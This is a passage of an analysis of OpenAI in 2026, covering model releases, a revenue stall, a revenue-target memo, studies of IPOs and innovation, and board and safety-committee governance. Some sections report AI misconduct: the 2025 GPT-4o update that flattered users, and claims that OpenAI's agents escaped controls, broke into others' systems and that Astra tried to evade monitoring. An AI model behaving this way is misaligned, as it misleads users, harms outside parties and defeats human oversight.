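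OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, as Fried (2026) reported that day in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Some reports imply a later date because customers got it in stages. Hall (2026) reports in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* that Business customers and those on the expensive Pro plans got it a day later, and Horne (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* that paid users and developers would get it over the following week. GPT-6.2 came out on November 17, according to Rojas (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. Chinese reports give November 18 because it was already past midnight in Beijing.

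Annualized revenue rose by about $22 billion in the third quarter, and at least $12 billion of that came by mid-August, more than two weeks before GPT-6 was released. Growth was slower in the second half of the quarter than in the first. GPT-6 may have helped keep sales rising, but the figures show no jump after its release. 新浪网 credits the third quarter's acceleration to GPT-5.6 Sol and ChatGPT Work.

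GPT-6.2 was on general sale for only the last two weeks of the two-month stall. If sales had been following OpenAI's internal outlook until then, annualized revenue would have been between $56 billion and $59 billion on November 17, depending on whether the outlook was for the end of November or December. For GPT-6.2 alone to explain the shortfall, that figure would have had to fall by $6 billion to $9 billion in two weeks. Monthly subscribers can't cut their spending that fast, so most of the cuts would have had to come from customers who pay by use. If those customers accounted for half of sales, they would have had to spend between a fifth and a third less.

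虎嗅网's *GPT-6.2“拉”了，一个神鬼二象性的模型* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 with a limited group for about two weeks before the launch. That could have spread a bad impression earlier, but it still does not explain October. The insiders who blamed GPT-6.2 may know things that aren't in the published figures. Forlini gives a more cautious version of their account, in which the model's reception was "at least partially" responsible.

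#### What customers thought of GPT-6.2

Eight minutes after GPT-6.2's release, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer called it basically unusable, according to 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026). Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who is usually patient with new models, found it very unstable and odd, and thought it was OpenAI's first frontier release since GPT-4.5 without clear progress. The developer Theo Browne complained that its explanations were hard to read and that long jobs stopped without a result. Forlini reports that Browne preferred an Anthropic model for coding but praised GPT-6.2's ability to operate a computer.

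Test results were better than these reactions suggest. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, with 62 points to 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Astra cost $4 per task on average, compared with $26.54 for Fable. But Astra's coding score was the same as its predecessor's, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower than the model it replaced, 虎嗅网 reports. Coding is an important use for business customers, so this weakness may have hurt OpenAI more than the overall score suggests.

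*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI thought some reviewers had missed improvements it made just before the release, but accepted that the model could be better to use. Ordinary users also complained. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that after the announcement, fans of the older model said its replacement was worse. If these users cancel their subscriptions, most of the effect on sales will come after November.

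#### Cheaper models and stronger rivals

Falling prices may explain the start of the stall better than the reception of GPT-6.2. Keverenge notes that since September OpenAI has concentrated on offering nearly the same ability at a much lower cost. It released GPT-6.1 Sol at its developer conference that month. 极客公园 reports that the latest Sol kept the same price, $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) GPT-6 Astra had cost five times as much. If a company moved half of its work from Astra to Sol, its bill would fall by 40%. It would then have to use the models about two-thirds more for OpenAI to earn as much from it as before.

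Tasks became cheaper again with GPT-6.2. OpenAI cut Astra's price per token by 20%, and on one test of professional work each task cost less than a third of what it had cost with GPT-6 Astra. A customer doing such work would have to buy more than three times as many tasks to spend as much as before. Brockman argued that efficiency helps increase revenue, but it does so only if demand grows faster than the cost of each task falls. OpenAI has not published usage figures that would show whether this happened in October and November.

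Competition probably contributed too. Anthropic has won many business customers, and Google's Neon model has been taking market share since late November, according to data Forlini cites from the model marketplace OpenRouter. Neon came out too late to explain the stall in October, but it could prolong it.

#### Whether another target would have helped

The choice of target is an even weaker explanation for the stall than GPT-6.2. OpenAI announced the revenue target on December 3, so the summer's fast growth and the flat autumn both happened under the old approach. The company had also missed a user target. It had aimed to reach 1 billion users early in 2026 but announced that number only at the end of July, and American media blamed growing competition, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Product quality, prices and rivals can make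 a company miss either kind of target.

A target can still affect quality by changing what staff work on. Programmers are a small part of ChatGPT's audience but pay well, so a revenue target gives a team more reason than a user target to fix a weak coding score. The shorter planning horizon could lower quality, however. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 75 days after GPT-6 and was still changing it shortly before the launch. If staff rush a model out to bring sales forward, OpenAI may lose customers who would have paid for a better one.

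### The comparison with Netflix

Netflix made a similar change. In April 2024, it announced that it would stop reporting quarterly subscriber numbers from 2025. It asked investors to judge it by revenue and operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs. It also said that the time customers spent watching was its best indicator of their satisfaction.

In its letter to shareholders, Netflix explained that subscriber growth had been a good sign of its potential when it had little revenue or profit. By 2024 it was very profitable and had begun to earn money from advertising and fees for extra members on an account. It also charged different prices in different countries, so one subscriber could be worth much more than another. Brockman could give the last two reasons, new sources of revenue and varying prices, for OpenAI. Investors were not immediately convinced, and Netflix's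 shares fell by about 9% the day after the letter.

After the change, Netflix's revenue rose 16% in 2025, to $45.2 billion, and its operating margin increased from about 27% to 29.5%. But revenue had also grown 16% in 2024, when Netflix still published subscriber numbers every quarter, so the new measures did not visibly speed up growth.

Netflix had about 260 million subscribers at the end of 2023, 302 million a year later and more than 325 million at the end of 2025. The average of each year's starting and ending totals rose roughly 12%, from about 281 million in 2024 to 313 million in 2025. Most of the 16% growth in revenue that year therefore still came from having more subscribers, though Netflix no longer reported the number regularly.

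Netflix is only partly comparable to OpenAI because it changed what it told investors. Its letter did not instruct employees to choose projects by expected revenue, as Brockman's memo did. Netflix's old measure was also closer to revenue than weekly users are, because it counted paid memberships, while more than nine in ten ChatGPT users do not pay.

Netflix spends most of its money making and licensing programs, and one more viewer adds little to that cost. OpenAI needs computing power for every answer, so it has more reason to watch what each extra sale costs. Yet Netflix paired revenue with operating margin, which would fall if managers increased sales by selling at a loss. No second measure of that kind appears in accounts of Brockman's memo.

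## Do companies that go public cut long-term work?

Companies tend to do less original research of their own after going public, but many find it easier to pay for large, expensive projects, and OpenAI needs both kinds of work.

### Why a listing might change a company's horizon

A listed company in the United States reports its results every quarter, and investors compare them with what analysts expected. Investors who dislike a result can sell in seconds, which a private company's shareholders usually can't do. Managers often receive much of their pay in shares and can lose their jobs if the share price falls. A low price also makes the company cheaper for a rival to buy.

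Jeremy Stein showed in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) why managers might sacrifice long-term value even when investors understand what they are doing. Suppose a company can cut $100 million of research this quarter, at a cost of $150 million later. Investors can't see the cut, and they take each extra dollar of profit as a sign that the company is worth $5 more, so the cut could raise its market value by $500 million. Investors soon learn to expect such cuts and discount every company's profits accordingly, so the cuts no longer fool them. But a manager who keeps the research now reports $100 million less than investors expect, and they conclude that business is bad. Every manager therefore makes the cut, and every company ends up $50 million worse off.

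For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal asked 401 financial executives what their companies might do if profits looked likely to fall short of a target near the end of a quarter. About 80% said they would cut spending in areas such as research, advertising and maintenance. About 55% said they would delay a new project, even if that slightly reduced the company's value. The question was hypothetical, so the answers don't show how often companies do these things, but the executives had little reason to exaggerate behavior that reflects badly on them.

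The executives were protecting profits, whereas OpenAI has chosen revenue as its main measure. Cutting a research budget raises this quarter's profit but not its sales, so a revenue target removes the most direct reason to cut. OpenAI still has a reason to cut research, because research uses chips that could bring in revenue by serving paying customers.

A listing can also give a company more time, because people who buy new shares can't ask the company for their money back and can only sell the shares to someone else. Shares also suit research better than loans, because a lender gains nothing extra from a great discovery and can't recover much from a failed experiment. Bernstein (2012), in *IPOs and Innovation*, concluded that theory alone can't settle whether easier access to capital outweighs market pressure and staff departures.

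OpenAI's alternative to going public is to raise more money privately. That also creates short-term pressure, because a company that has to persuade a few large investors every several months needs good recent figures.

### Companies that listed and companies that withdrew

Comparing companies before and after their IPOs would be misleading, because many go public just after a breakthrough and their research would probably become more ordinary afterwards even if they stayed private. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) instead compares companies that completed an IPO with companies that filed for one and then withdrew.

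According to the draft version, Bernstein (2011), the sample was companies with patents that filed to go public between 1985 and 2003, of which 1,488 listed and 323 withdrew. Bernstein measured a patent's quality by how often later patents cited it in the year it was approved and the next three years. He divided that number by the average for patents of the same year and technology, so a score of 1 is average.

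Companies that withdraw their filings may have weaker prospects, which would bias the comparison. Bernstein addressed this by using changes in the NASDAQ index during the two months after each filing. The index rose an average of 3% for companies that went on to list and fell 6% for those that withdrew. A brief market fall can lead a company to stay private, but it should have little other effect on the quality of its research years later.

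The table adapts an example from the draft and uses invented numbers. Companies with strong, middling and weak prospects would score 3, 2 and 1 if they stayed private, and listing lowers any company's score by 0.5. Only companies with middling prospects decide whether to list based on the market.

| Prospects | Market rises after filing | Market falls after filing |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | lists, scores 2.5 | lists, scores 2.5 |
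| Middling | lists, scores 1.5 | withdraws, scores 2 |
| Weak | withdraws, scores 1 | withdraws, scores 1 |

Listing lowers a company's score by 0.5, even though companies that listed average 2.17 and those that withdrew average 1.33. The effect can be calculated by comparing the columns for rising and falling markets. The average score is 1.67 when the market rises and 1.83 when it falls, a difference of −0.17. Two thirds of companies list in a rising market and one third in a falling one, so the market changed the decision of one third. Dividing −0.17 by one third gives the effect of −0.5.

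Bernstein also checked whether the market swings could have affected research other than by changing whether a company listed. Companies that faced a falling market were much like others that filed in the same year. Swings after a company had decided whether to list did not predict the quality of its later patents.

With this method, he found that going public reduced citations per patent by about 40% over five years, while the number of patents did not change. In the draft, the companies that went public had received 89% more citations than average before they filed. A 40% fall from that level would leave them about 13% above average.

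Part of the decline came from inventors leaving. They were about 18% more likely to leave companies that went public, and the quality of patents from those who stayed fell by 48%, according to Stanford GSB (2013), where Bernstein taught. The companies also hired new inventors and bought other firms. Patents acquired this way made up almost a third of their portfolios in the five years after the IPO and were better than the ones the companies now produced themselves.

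Shortsighted managers are only one possible explanation for the fall in quality. Bernstein considered two others. Private companies may do too much adventurous research, or new capital may let a company concentrate on selling what it has already invented. He found some support for the idea that managers worry about their careers. In the draft, the decline was smaller and fewer inventors left when the chief executive also chaired the board and was therefore harder to dismiss.

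Wies and Moorman, in *Going Public* (2015), found a similar pattern in a very different industry. They studied about 40,000 consumer product launches between 1980 and 2011. Companies that went public introduced more new products but fewer breakthroughs. Because Wies and Moorman counted products rather than patents, the result doesn't depend on whether citations are a good measure of originality.

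### Investment and the need for outside money

*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compared public companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries. Private American companies rarely publish accounts, so the researchers used a new database of them. It covered about 300,000 sets of annual accounts from 2001 to 2011, according to Asker and Ljungqvist's *Public Companies Exhibit Investment Myopia*. Public companies invested substantially less than private ones and raised investment less when opportunities improved. The gap was widest in industries where share prices react most to news about profits, where pressure from investors should be strongest.

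Their data covered spending on fixed assets such as buildings and machines, but not research. Naomi Feldman and colleagues used US tax returns, which include research spending, and reached the opposite conclusion in *The Long and Short of It* (2018). They found that public companies invested more than comparable private ones, especially in research. Companies also devoted a larger share of their investment to research after an IPO, and a smaller share if they later went private again.

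Bernstein's result and Feldman's can both be true, because a company can spend more on research while choosing safer projects. Asker's result and Feldman's are harder to reconcile. The two teams used different data and different ways of matching companies, so it remains doubtful that listed companies generally invest less.

In *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?* (2016), Erik Gilje and Jérôme Taillard followed 74,670 natural gas projects in the United States. When opportunities improved, private companies responded less than public ones. The private companies adjusted their cheaper drilling, but often sold public companies the projects that needed a lot of capital. For expensive projects, access to money seems to have mattered more than freedom from quarterly reports.

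In *Financial Dependence and Innovation* (2017), Viral Acharya and Zhaoxia Xu found something similar for innovation. In industries that rely on outside finance, public companies produced more patents than comparable private ones, and the patents were better and more novel. Public companies had no significant advantage in industries where companies could mostly fund themselves.

This is hard to reconcile with Bernstein's results, because his sample consisted largely of electronics, software, drug and medical equipment companies, many of which also need outside money. Acharya and Xu tried in several ways to account for the possibility that better innovators choose to list, but Bernstein's use of market swings separates cause from selection more convincingly. However, his method measures the effect only for companies that a market fall could keep private, like those with middling prospects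 in the example.

### How well the studies fit OpenAI

OpenAI relies on investors for about 56% of its 2026 spending, because it is expected to burn $45 billion in cash that year. Its largest commitments are for data centers, which are more like expensive gas wells than patents. Going public is therefore more likely to lengthen OpenAI's planning horizon for computing capacity than to shorten it, provided that investors want the shares.

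Bernstein's findings are more relevant to OpenAI's research staff, but a listing may change less for them than for the inventors in his sample. One of his explanations is that people work less hard on new ideas, or leave, once they can sell their shares. Many of OpenAI's staff could already do so. In October 2025, Reuters reported that current and former employees had sold $6.6 billion of shares to investors. OpenAI can also buy other companies without a listing, and in May 2025 it agreed to pay about $6.5 billion in its own shares for the device company io.

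The private companies in Asker's data are also a poor match for OpenAI. Asker and colleagues assumed that a private company with few owners faces little short-term pressure. OpenAI has many outside investors, and its quarterly figures leak to the press, so it may already face some of that pressure. But share prices in its industry react strongly to news about sales, as they did on December 4. If listed AI companies behave like those in Asker's most sensitive industries, going public could add considerable pressure.

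Brockman shortened the horizon of most projects before any listing. Bernstein's method would largely miss such a change because he compared companies that had all prepared for an IPO. If they all shortened their plans while preparing, the effect would cancel out. A company about to list has a clear reason to bring sales forward, since buyers will study its latest accounts. Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and T. J. Wong found in 1998 that some companies make their profits look better around an IPO, and that the shares of those that did this most aggressively later did worse.

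### Does AI change too fast for two-year plans?

Brockman justified the six-month horizon by citing the speed of AI development. He had given good examples of this in his September interview with Thompson, which 卜 summarizes in Chinese in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”*.

For about two years, he said, developers had to write a separate connector for each program they wanted an AI system to use, and the system could not use programs without an API. Many of those connectors are now unnecessary because Astra can operate ordinary software much as a person does. OpenAI's staff also spent part of 2026 writing instructions that showed its models how to do things inside the company. Brockman compared these instructions to training wheels. They lost their value in less than a year, when staff found that Astra performed worse with them because it could find better methods by itself.

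The same interview contains examples of work that takes much longer. Astra was OpenAI's first model trained on more than 100,000 graphics chips, and the data centers for those chips had to be built first. OpenAI is also designing its own chip, Jalapeño. AI helps with the design, but the company still has to get the chip manufactured, tested and installed.

OpenAI's research history also counts against a general six-month rule. The company published its first GPT model in June 2018 and had no commercial product based on the series until it opened its API two years later. ChatGPT followed in November 2022. In October 2021, OpenAI researchers described how to train a model to check solutions to math problems, an early step toward reasoning models, and the company released the first of those, o1, almost three years later. An accurate six-month sales forecast would have shown almost no revenue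 from the 2021 work, yet Brockman now expects reasoning models to be the main foundation of OpenAI's revenue.

Research may go faster as AI systems do more of it, which would strengthen Brockman's argument. But some delays will shrink less. For example, even if an AI model designs a drug quickly, doctors have to watch patients for months or years to learn whether it is safe.

The effect of "a shorter time horizon" largely depends on whether it means that a project must make money within six months or that managers should review it after six months. Frequent reviews can make long research more attractive. Suppose a project has four six-month stages, each costing $50 million. After each stage, there is a 50% chance that the team finds the idea doesn't work. If the project passes all four, it brings in $3 billion. The chance of that is 1 in 16, so the expected income is about $188 million, ignoring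 discounting and later costs.

| How the company manages the project | Expected cost | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for all four stages whatever happens | $200 million | loss of about $12 million |
| Reviews every six months and stops after a failure | $94 million | gain of about $94 million |
| Requires sales within six months | nothing | nothing, because it never starts |

The faster a field changes, the more a company gains from such reviews, because it has more chances to drop an idea that a rival has overtaken. But rapid change is a weak reason to require sales within six months, because a company that leaves rivals to do the research that makes today's products obsolete will learn about the next change from them. Brockman was referring to "most projects", which leaves room for longer ones, but it is unclear from the published quotations which kind of six-month limit he meant.

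### Protections for long-term work

Brockman's exceptions for drug development and general reasoning models are the only reported protections for particular projects. They are statements of intent that he could withdraw in another memo. Neither comes with a published budget, a fixed share of computing power or a promised number of years.

OpenAI's board has firmer protection from outside shareholders, because the Foundation has the right to appoint the directors regardless of the size of its stake. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy (2026), a critic of the restructuring, traces this control to a special Class N share and considers it a matter for the SEC. The arrangement has an advantage for long-term work, because impatient investors can't vote the directors out and a rival can't gain control of the board just by buying shares.

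Anthropic divided power differently when it listed on November 19. Its founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and an independent trust can appoint most of the directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Two people familiar with the plan told The Information that the founders' extra votes were meant to help shield them from pressure by outside shareholders (*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*). Nobody has reported a similar plan for Altman or Brockman.

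Bernstein's finding about chief executives who also chair the board suggests that such insulation helps, and Google is an encouraging example. Its founders kept control through shares with ten votes each when it listed in 2004, which let its managers be patient. In 2017, eight of its researchers published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. But the founders' voting control gave those researchers no reason to stay, and all eight later left, mostly for startups, though one has since returned.

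The Foundation's control of the board doesn't protect OpenAI from needing money. If the share price fell sharply, the Foundation's directors would keep their seats, but the company would have to sell more shares to raise the same amount and might lose staff whose pay had shrunk. The directors could then decide for themselves to cut slow projects. OpenAI's registration statement will have to disclose the voting rights of its shares and how it pays its top executives. It probably won't disclose how much computing power the company sets aside for work with no foreseeable sales.

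## Can safety and the mission prevail when they cost revenue?

OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety questions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation can stop a release no matter how much it would earn. These rules bind a handful of directors, but Brockman's memo went to the staff, who make many choices that affect safety before any director hears of them.

### What directors must consider

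The attorneys general of Delaware and California secured the rules when they allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025. Delaware's conditions appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025).

In most decisions, the directors of OpenAI Group weigh the mission, shareholders' money and the interests of other people the business affects. On safety and security, the company's certificate of incorporation (its founding legal document) allows them to consider only the mission. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". If a model would earn $2 billion but might help someone make a biological weapon, OpenAI's directors may not weigh the $2 billion against the danger, though other companies' directors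 could.

The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases its models. It can demand extra safeguards or halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The company also agreed to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the Group's board, but he can attend all its meetings and gets the same information as its directors.

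| Decision | Who makes it | What they may consider |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model is safe enough to release | the Group's directors, unless the committee stops them | only the mission |
| Which products to build, what to charge, what target to give staff | the Group's managers and directors | the mission, shareholders' money and other people's interests |
| Who sits on the Group's board | the Foundation's board | the mission |
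| Whether to change the Group's mission or weaken the Foundation's special shares | the Group, with the Foundation's written approval | the mission, for the Foundation's part |

A revenue target belongs in the second row, so Brockman's memo does not break the rule on safety. Brockman is also not a director, since Altman is the only director who works for the company. But a decision in the second row can still affect safety. If a team drops a plan for better safety tests because it would not bring in sales, the committee may never learn that the plan existed.

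It is also unclear how much falls under "safety and security". Not For Private Gain, a campaign by advocacy groups that opposed the restructuring, noted in November 2025 that the attorneys general interpreted the term to include everything the committee decides. The campaign complained in a later review, Not For Private Gain (2026), that OpenAI had not published its own interpretation. Releasing a dangerous model is plainly a safety issue, but dividing chips between safety research and paying customers may not be, and a revenue target is likely to influence the division of chips more.

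The wording leaves another gap. It bars directors from considering shareholders' profits, but OpenAI's leaders argue that revenue pays for the computing power the mission requires. A director who accepts that argument could vote against a delay because it would slow the mission, without considering shareholders at all. The rule is therefore weakest against directors who sincerely believe that more revenue serves the mission. Nobody has reported a director reasoning this way, and a court might reject it.

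### Who can enforce the rules

The Foundation can replace the Group's directors. If the Foundation itself fails to protect safety and the mission, the attorneys general of Delaware and California can act. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. California's can take a dispute over the state's agreement with OpenAI to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end that agreement without the state's consent.

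California also gets regular meetings with OpenAI and 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a new mission for the Group or weaker rights for its special shares. The notice does not give the state a veto, so an attorney general who objected would have to persuade OpenAI to drop the plan or go to court.

Delaware law lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation sue if its directors fail to balance the interests the law requires them to balance. In a private company, those who sue must hold at least 2% of the shares, which would be worth about $17 billion at OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough. A listing would therefore let thousands of investors bring a case that only a few could bring now.

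Shareholders could also use such a case to argue that directors cared too little about profit in ordinary business decisions. They would rarely win, because the law protects directors who are well informed, have no conflict of interest and make a decision that a sensible person could approve. ChatGPT users and people who fear what OpenAI might build cannot sue under this law unless they own shares.

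### What changed in 2026 and what a listing would change

The main legal terms stayed the same through at least September 2026, when Not For Private Gain found no amendments to the Group's certificate and no sign that the Foundation had given up its special shares.

In July, David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards. Both run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers, which the campaign considers a possible conflict of interest. In September, Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee. His appointment met the requirement for a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. The other nine of the Foundation's eleven directors sit on both boards.

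Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A board that wanted only a friendly director would probably have chosen someone else. But he is one of eleven directors, and he said that joining did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices.

Critics also object that OpenAI dropped an explicit reference to safety from its mission. Fortune (2026) quotes a scholar, Ebrahim, who thinks the new wording signals that OpenAI now ranks profits above the safety of its products. The rule for directors weakens this objection, because it explicitly mentions safety and security and excludes profit from decisions about them.

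A listing would not by itself cancel any of these protections, and the Group needs the Foundation's approval to create most new kinds of shares that can vote on directors. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's rights and the committee's contract will remain in force after the listing.

However, the Foundation's directors could decide to give up the special shares, and the California agreement protects the Foundation's control only "so long as" it holds them. Investors might pay more for a company without such shares, and nine of the eleven Foundation directors who would consider the offer also sit on the company's board. As Bracy points out, the Foundation could instead sell its ordinary shares and keep control. It would then lose its financial reason to favor revenue, but it would also lose its main source of money for charity.

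### Has the safety committee delayed anything?

In October 2025, Weissman, a critic quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter supplied some evidence in May 2026, testifying at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more information had led to delays many other times. He also said nobody had resisted.

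Brockman said in September 2026 that safety concerns had delayed launches. This is consistent with Kolter's statement, which is stronger evidence because Kolter was under oath and gave a number. Neither is known to have said which models were late, by how long or what the delays cost.

A committee that delays only unimportant releases has not shown that it can resist commercial pressure, so the cost of a delay matters. Suppose a model would bring in $6 billion evenly over a year. If a month's delay only postpones those sales, the present value of the revenue falls by about $45 million at a discount rate of 10%. If a rival's better model will end the sales on a fixed date, the company loses a month of sales, or about $500 million. Brockman's view that two years is an eternity in AI implies that the second case is common. Safety delays cost more when the field moves faster, which makes them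 harder for a company with a revenue target to accept.

#### The slowdown in August 2026

During 2026, OpenAI's AI agents repeatedly escaped their controls, and some broke into other organizations' systems. OpenAI said in August that it was slowing model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The company also paused some work on Astra as the model approached a dangerous level of hacking ability.

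This is good evidence that OpenAI will accept some delay, though the pause was short. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28 and released Astra six days later. On September 23, Altman promised more restraint (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). GPT-6.2 followed on November 17. These dates don't show a clear slowdown, but OpenAI could have been holding back larger, unannounced models.

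#### Limits on the committee's power

The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. At the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the business as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to play down the committee. But if its members rely on the company to identify dangers, they may not learn about those it overlooks.

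Directors also need staff and investors to accept their decisions. The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but nearly all the employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left, as Stokel-Walker recounts. The episode was not a contest between safety and sales, because the board had accused Altman of a lack of candor and had not blocked an unsafe product. But many of the employees had valuable shares to lose. After a listing, a halted launch could lower the share price the same day, and employees would see their losses within minutes.

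### When ChatGPT became too flattering

Brockman's critics usually worry about revenue, but the clearest case in which a commercial measure overrode a warning at OpenAI involved user approval.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind most ChatGPT conversations at the time. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

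OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its answers and adjusting it to produce more like those that score well. For this update, it added a score based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People often like being agreed with, and OpenAI concluded that the update's changes had together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. An honest answer to someone's poor business plan gets 8 on the main score and 5 from users' clicks, while a flattering answer gets 6 and 9. If only the main score counts, training favors the honest answer. Once clicks count for more than a third of the total, training favors the flattering one, even if nobody wants a dishonest model.

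OpenAI had a chance to catch the model's flattery before launch. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery. The update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions and launched, which it later called the wrong decision.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation, that people who tried the flattering version of ChatGPT were more likely to come back daily. In October 2025, after OpenAI had made the chatbot safer, its head of ChatGPT told staff that the new version was not connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

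#### What OpenAI changed

After the episode, OpenAI said it would test for flattery and treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block a launch. It reported that GPT-5, released in August 2025, gave flattering answers to less than 6% of prompts designed to provoke them, down from 14.5%. That month it also wrote that it cared less about how long people spent in ChatGPT than about whether they did what they came to do. The October goal was technically consistent with this, because it counted people rather than hours, but it gave staff a reason to make the chatbot more appealing again.

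OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5. Many users missed the older model's warmth, and within days OpenAI restored the model, but only for paying subscribers. OpenAI kept it until February 2026. The restored version predated the update that had made the model most flattering.

#### Would a revenue target help?

A revenue target should weaken OpenAI's incentive to make models that flatter business customers, who now provide more than half of its revenue. A bank that uses a model to check loan applications loses money if the model agrees with every applicant, and will probably switch to another supplier.

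Consumer subscribers, by contrast, pay the same monthly fee whether they send ten messages or a thousand, so OpenAI gains nothing directly from longer conversations and has to pay for the extra computing power. But it gains if people enjoy ChatGPT enough to renew. With 100 million subscribers paying about $230 a year each, keeping another 1% of them would be worth about $230 million a year.

Advertising rewards longer use more directly than subscriptions do. If flattery led people to see 5% more ads, OpenAI would earn about $150 million more a year at the pace ad revenue reached after Cyber Monday. If ad revenue reached the $25 billion OpenAI once projected for 2029, the same 5% would bring in $1.25 billion. Subscriptions are probably the larger temptation today, but advertising could overtake them within a few years.

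A revenue target would not have stopped the April 2025 update. In the trial, people liked the new version and came back to it, so a sales forecast based on the results would also have supported the launch. That forecast would have left out the harm. Families have since sued OpenAI over deaths they blame on ChatGPT, but lawsuits take years, and time-discounted revenue does not subtract any damages OpenAI has to pay. The testers who warned about the update could have prevented the mistake if they had been able to block the release.

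### Cybersecurity as a business and a danger

The conflict between revenue and safety is easiest to see in cybersecurity, because the skill OpenAI sells is also dangerous. A model that finds a flaw in a bank's software can help the bank repair it or help a thief exploit it.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, making it the first OpenAI model to reach that level. With the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said this called for stronger safeguards, and it released the model two days later.

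On the day of the release, Brockman hosted a summit at OpenAI's headquarters for roughly 300 security executives (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI is hosting 300 security leaders at its HQ on Thursday*). The guests included people from the hundred largest American companies, the customers a seller of security tools would want to meet. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI also said Astra could at times try to evade human monitoring. By December, OpenAI was citing cybersecurity as a source of new business.

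OpenAI also pledged $1 billion in subsidized access, training and technical support for organizations that protect critical services. It started with American water utilities, electric grid operators, local governments, community banks and nonprofits. Many of them cannot afford skilled security staff, so the help could prevent serious harm, but most of it would add little to a revenue forecast.

The pledge shows that OpenAI will spend on security work with little immediate return, but it is a weak test of whether safety can prevail over revenue. The pledge equals less than 3% of the $35 billion in sales OpenAI expects for 2026. If OpenAI values subsidized access at the normal price, providing it costs the company less than giving the same sum in cash, and some recipients may become paying customers. OpenAI also made the pledge three months before the memo, so anyone proposing something similar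 today would first have to explain what it would sell.

OpenAI argues that wide access is a safety measure. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders can use the best AI before attackers get equally capable tools. If that is right, every month of delay leaves more systems exposed, and selling quickly makes the world safer. The company also wants governments to require AI developers and their customers to secure their systems, which would increase demand for the tools it sells. The argument may still be sound, but OpenAI has less reason to look for its flaws because it profits from it.

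Decisions about who gets access will test this argument. Suppose 10,000 organizations apply to use a powerful hacking model and ten of them are fronts for criminals. A strict check would stop nine of the ten, but it would also turn away 1,000 honest applicants who would each have paid $50,000. The revenue forecast would include the $50 million in lost sales but not the benefit of preventing attacks, unless someone estimated how many customers OpenAI would lose after a scandal.

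People were already arguing about this part of the business before the memo. In November, the headline of The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* linked his plans to a conflict over safety. The article opens with the August call in which Brockman told Dresser, the chief revenue officer, that her time at OpenAI was ending. The headline does not identify his opponents, who could be colleagues, regulators or rivals, and it does not report that he overruled a safety objection.

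### The proposal for limits on AI capability

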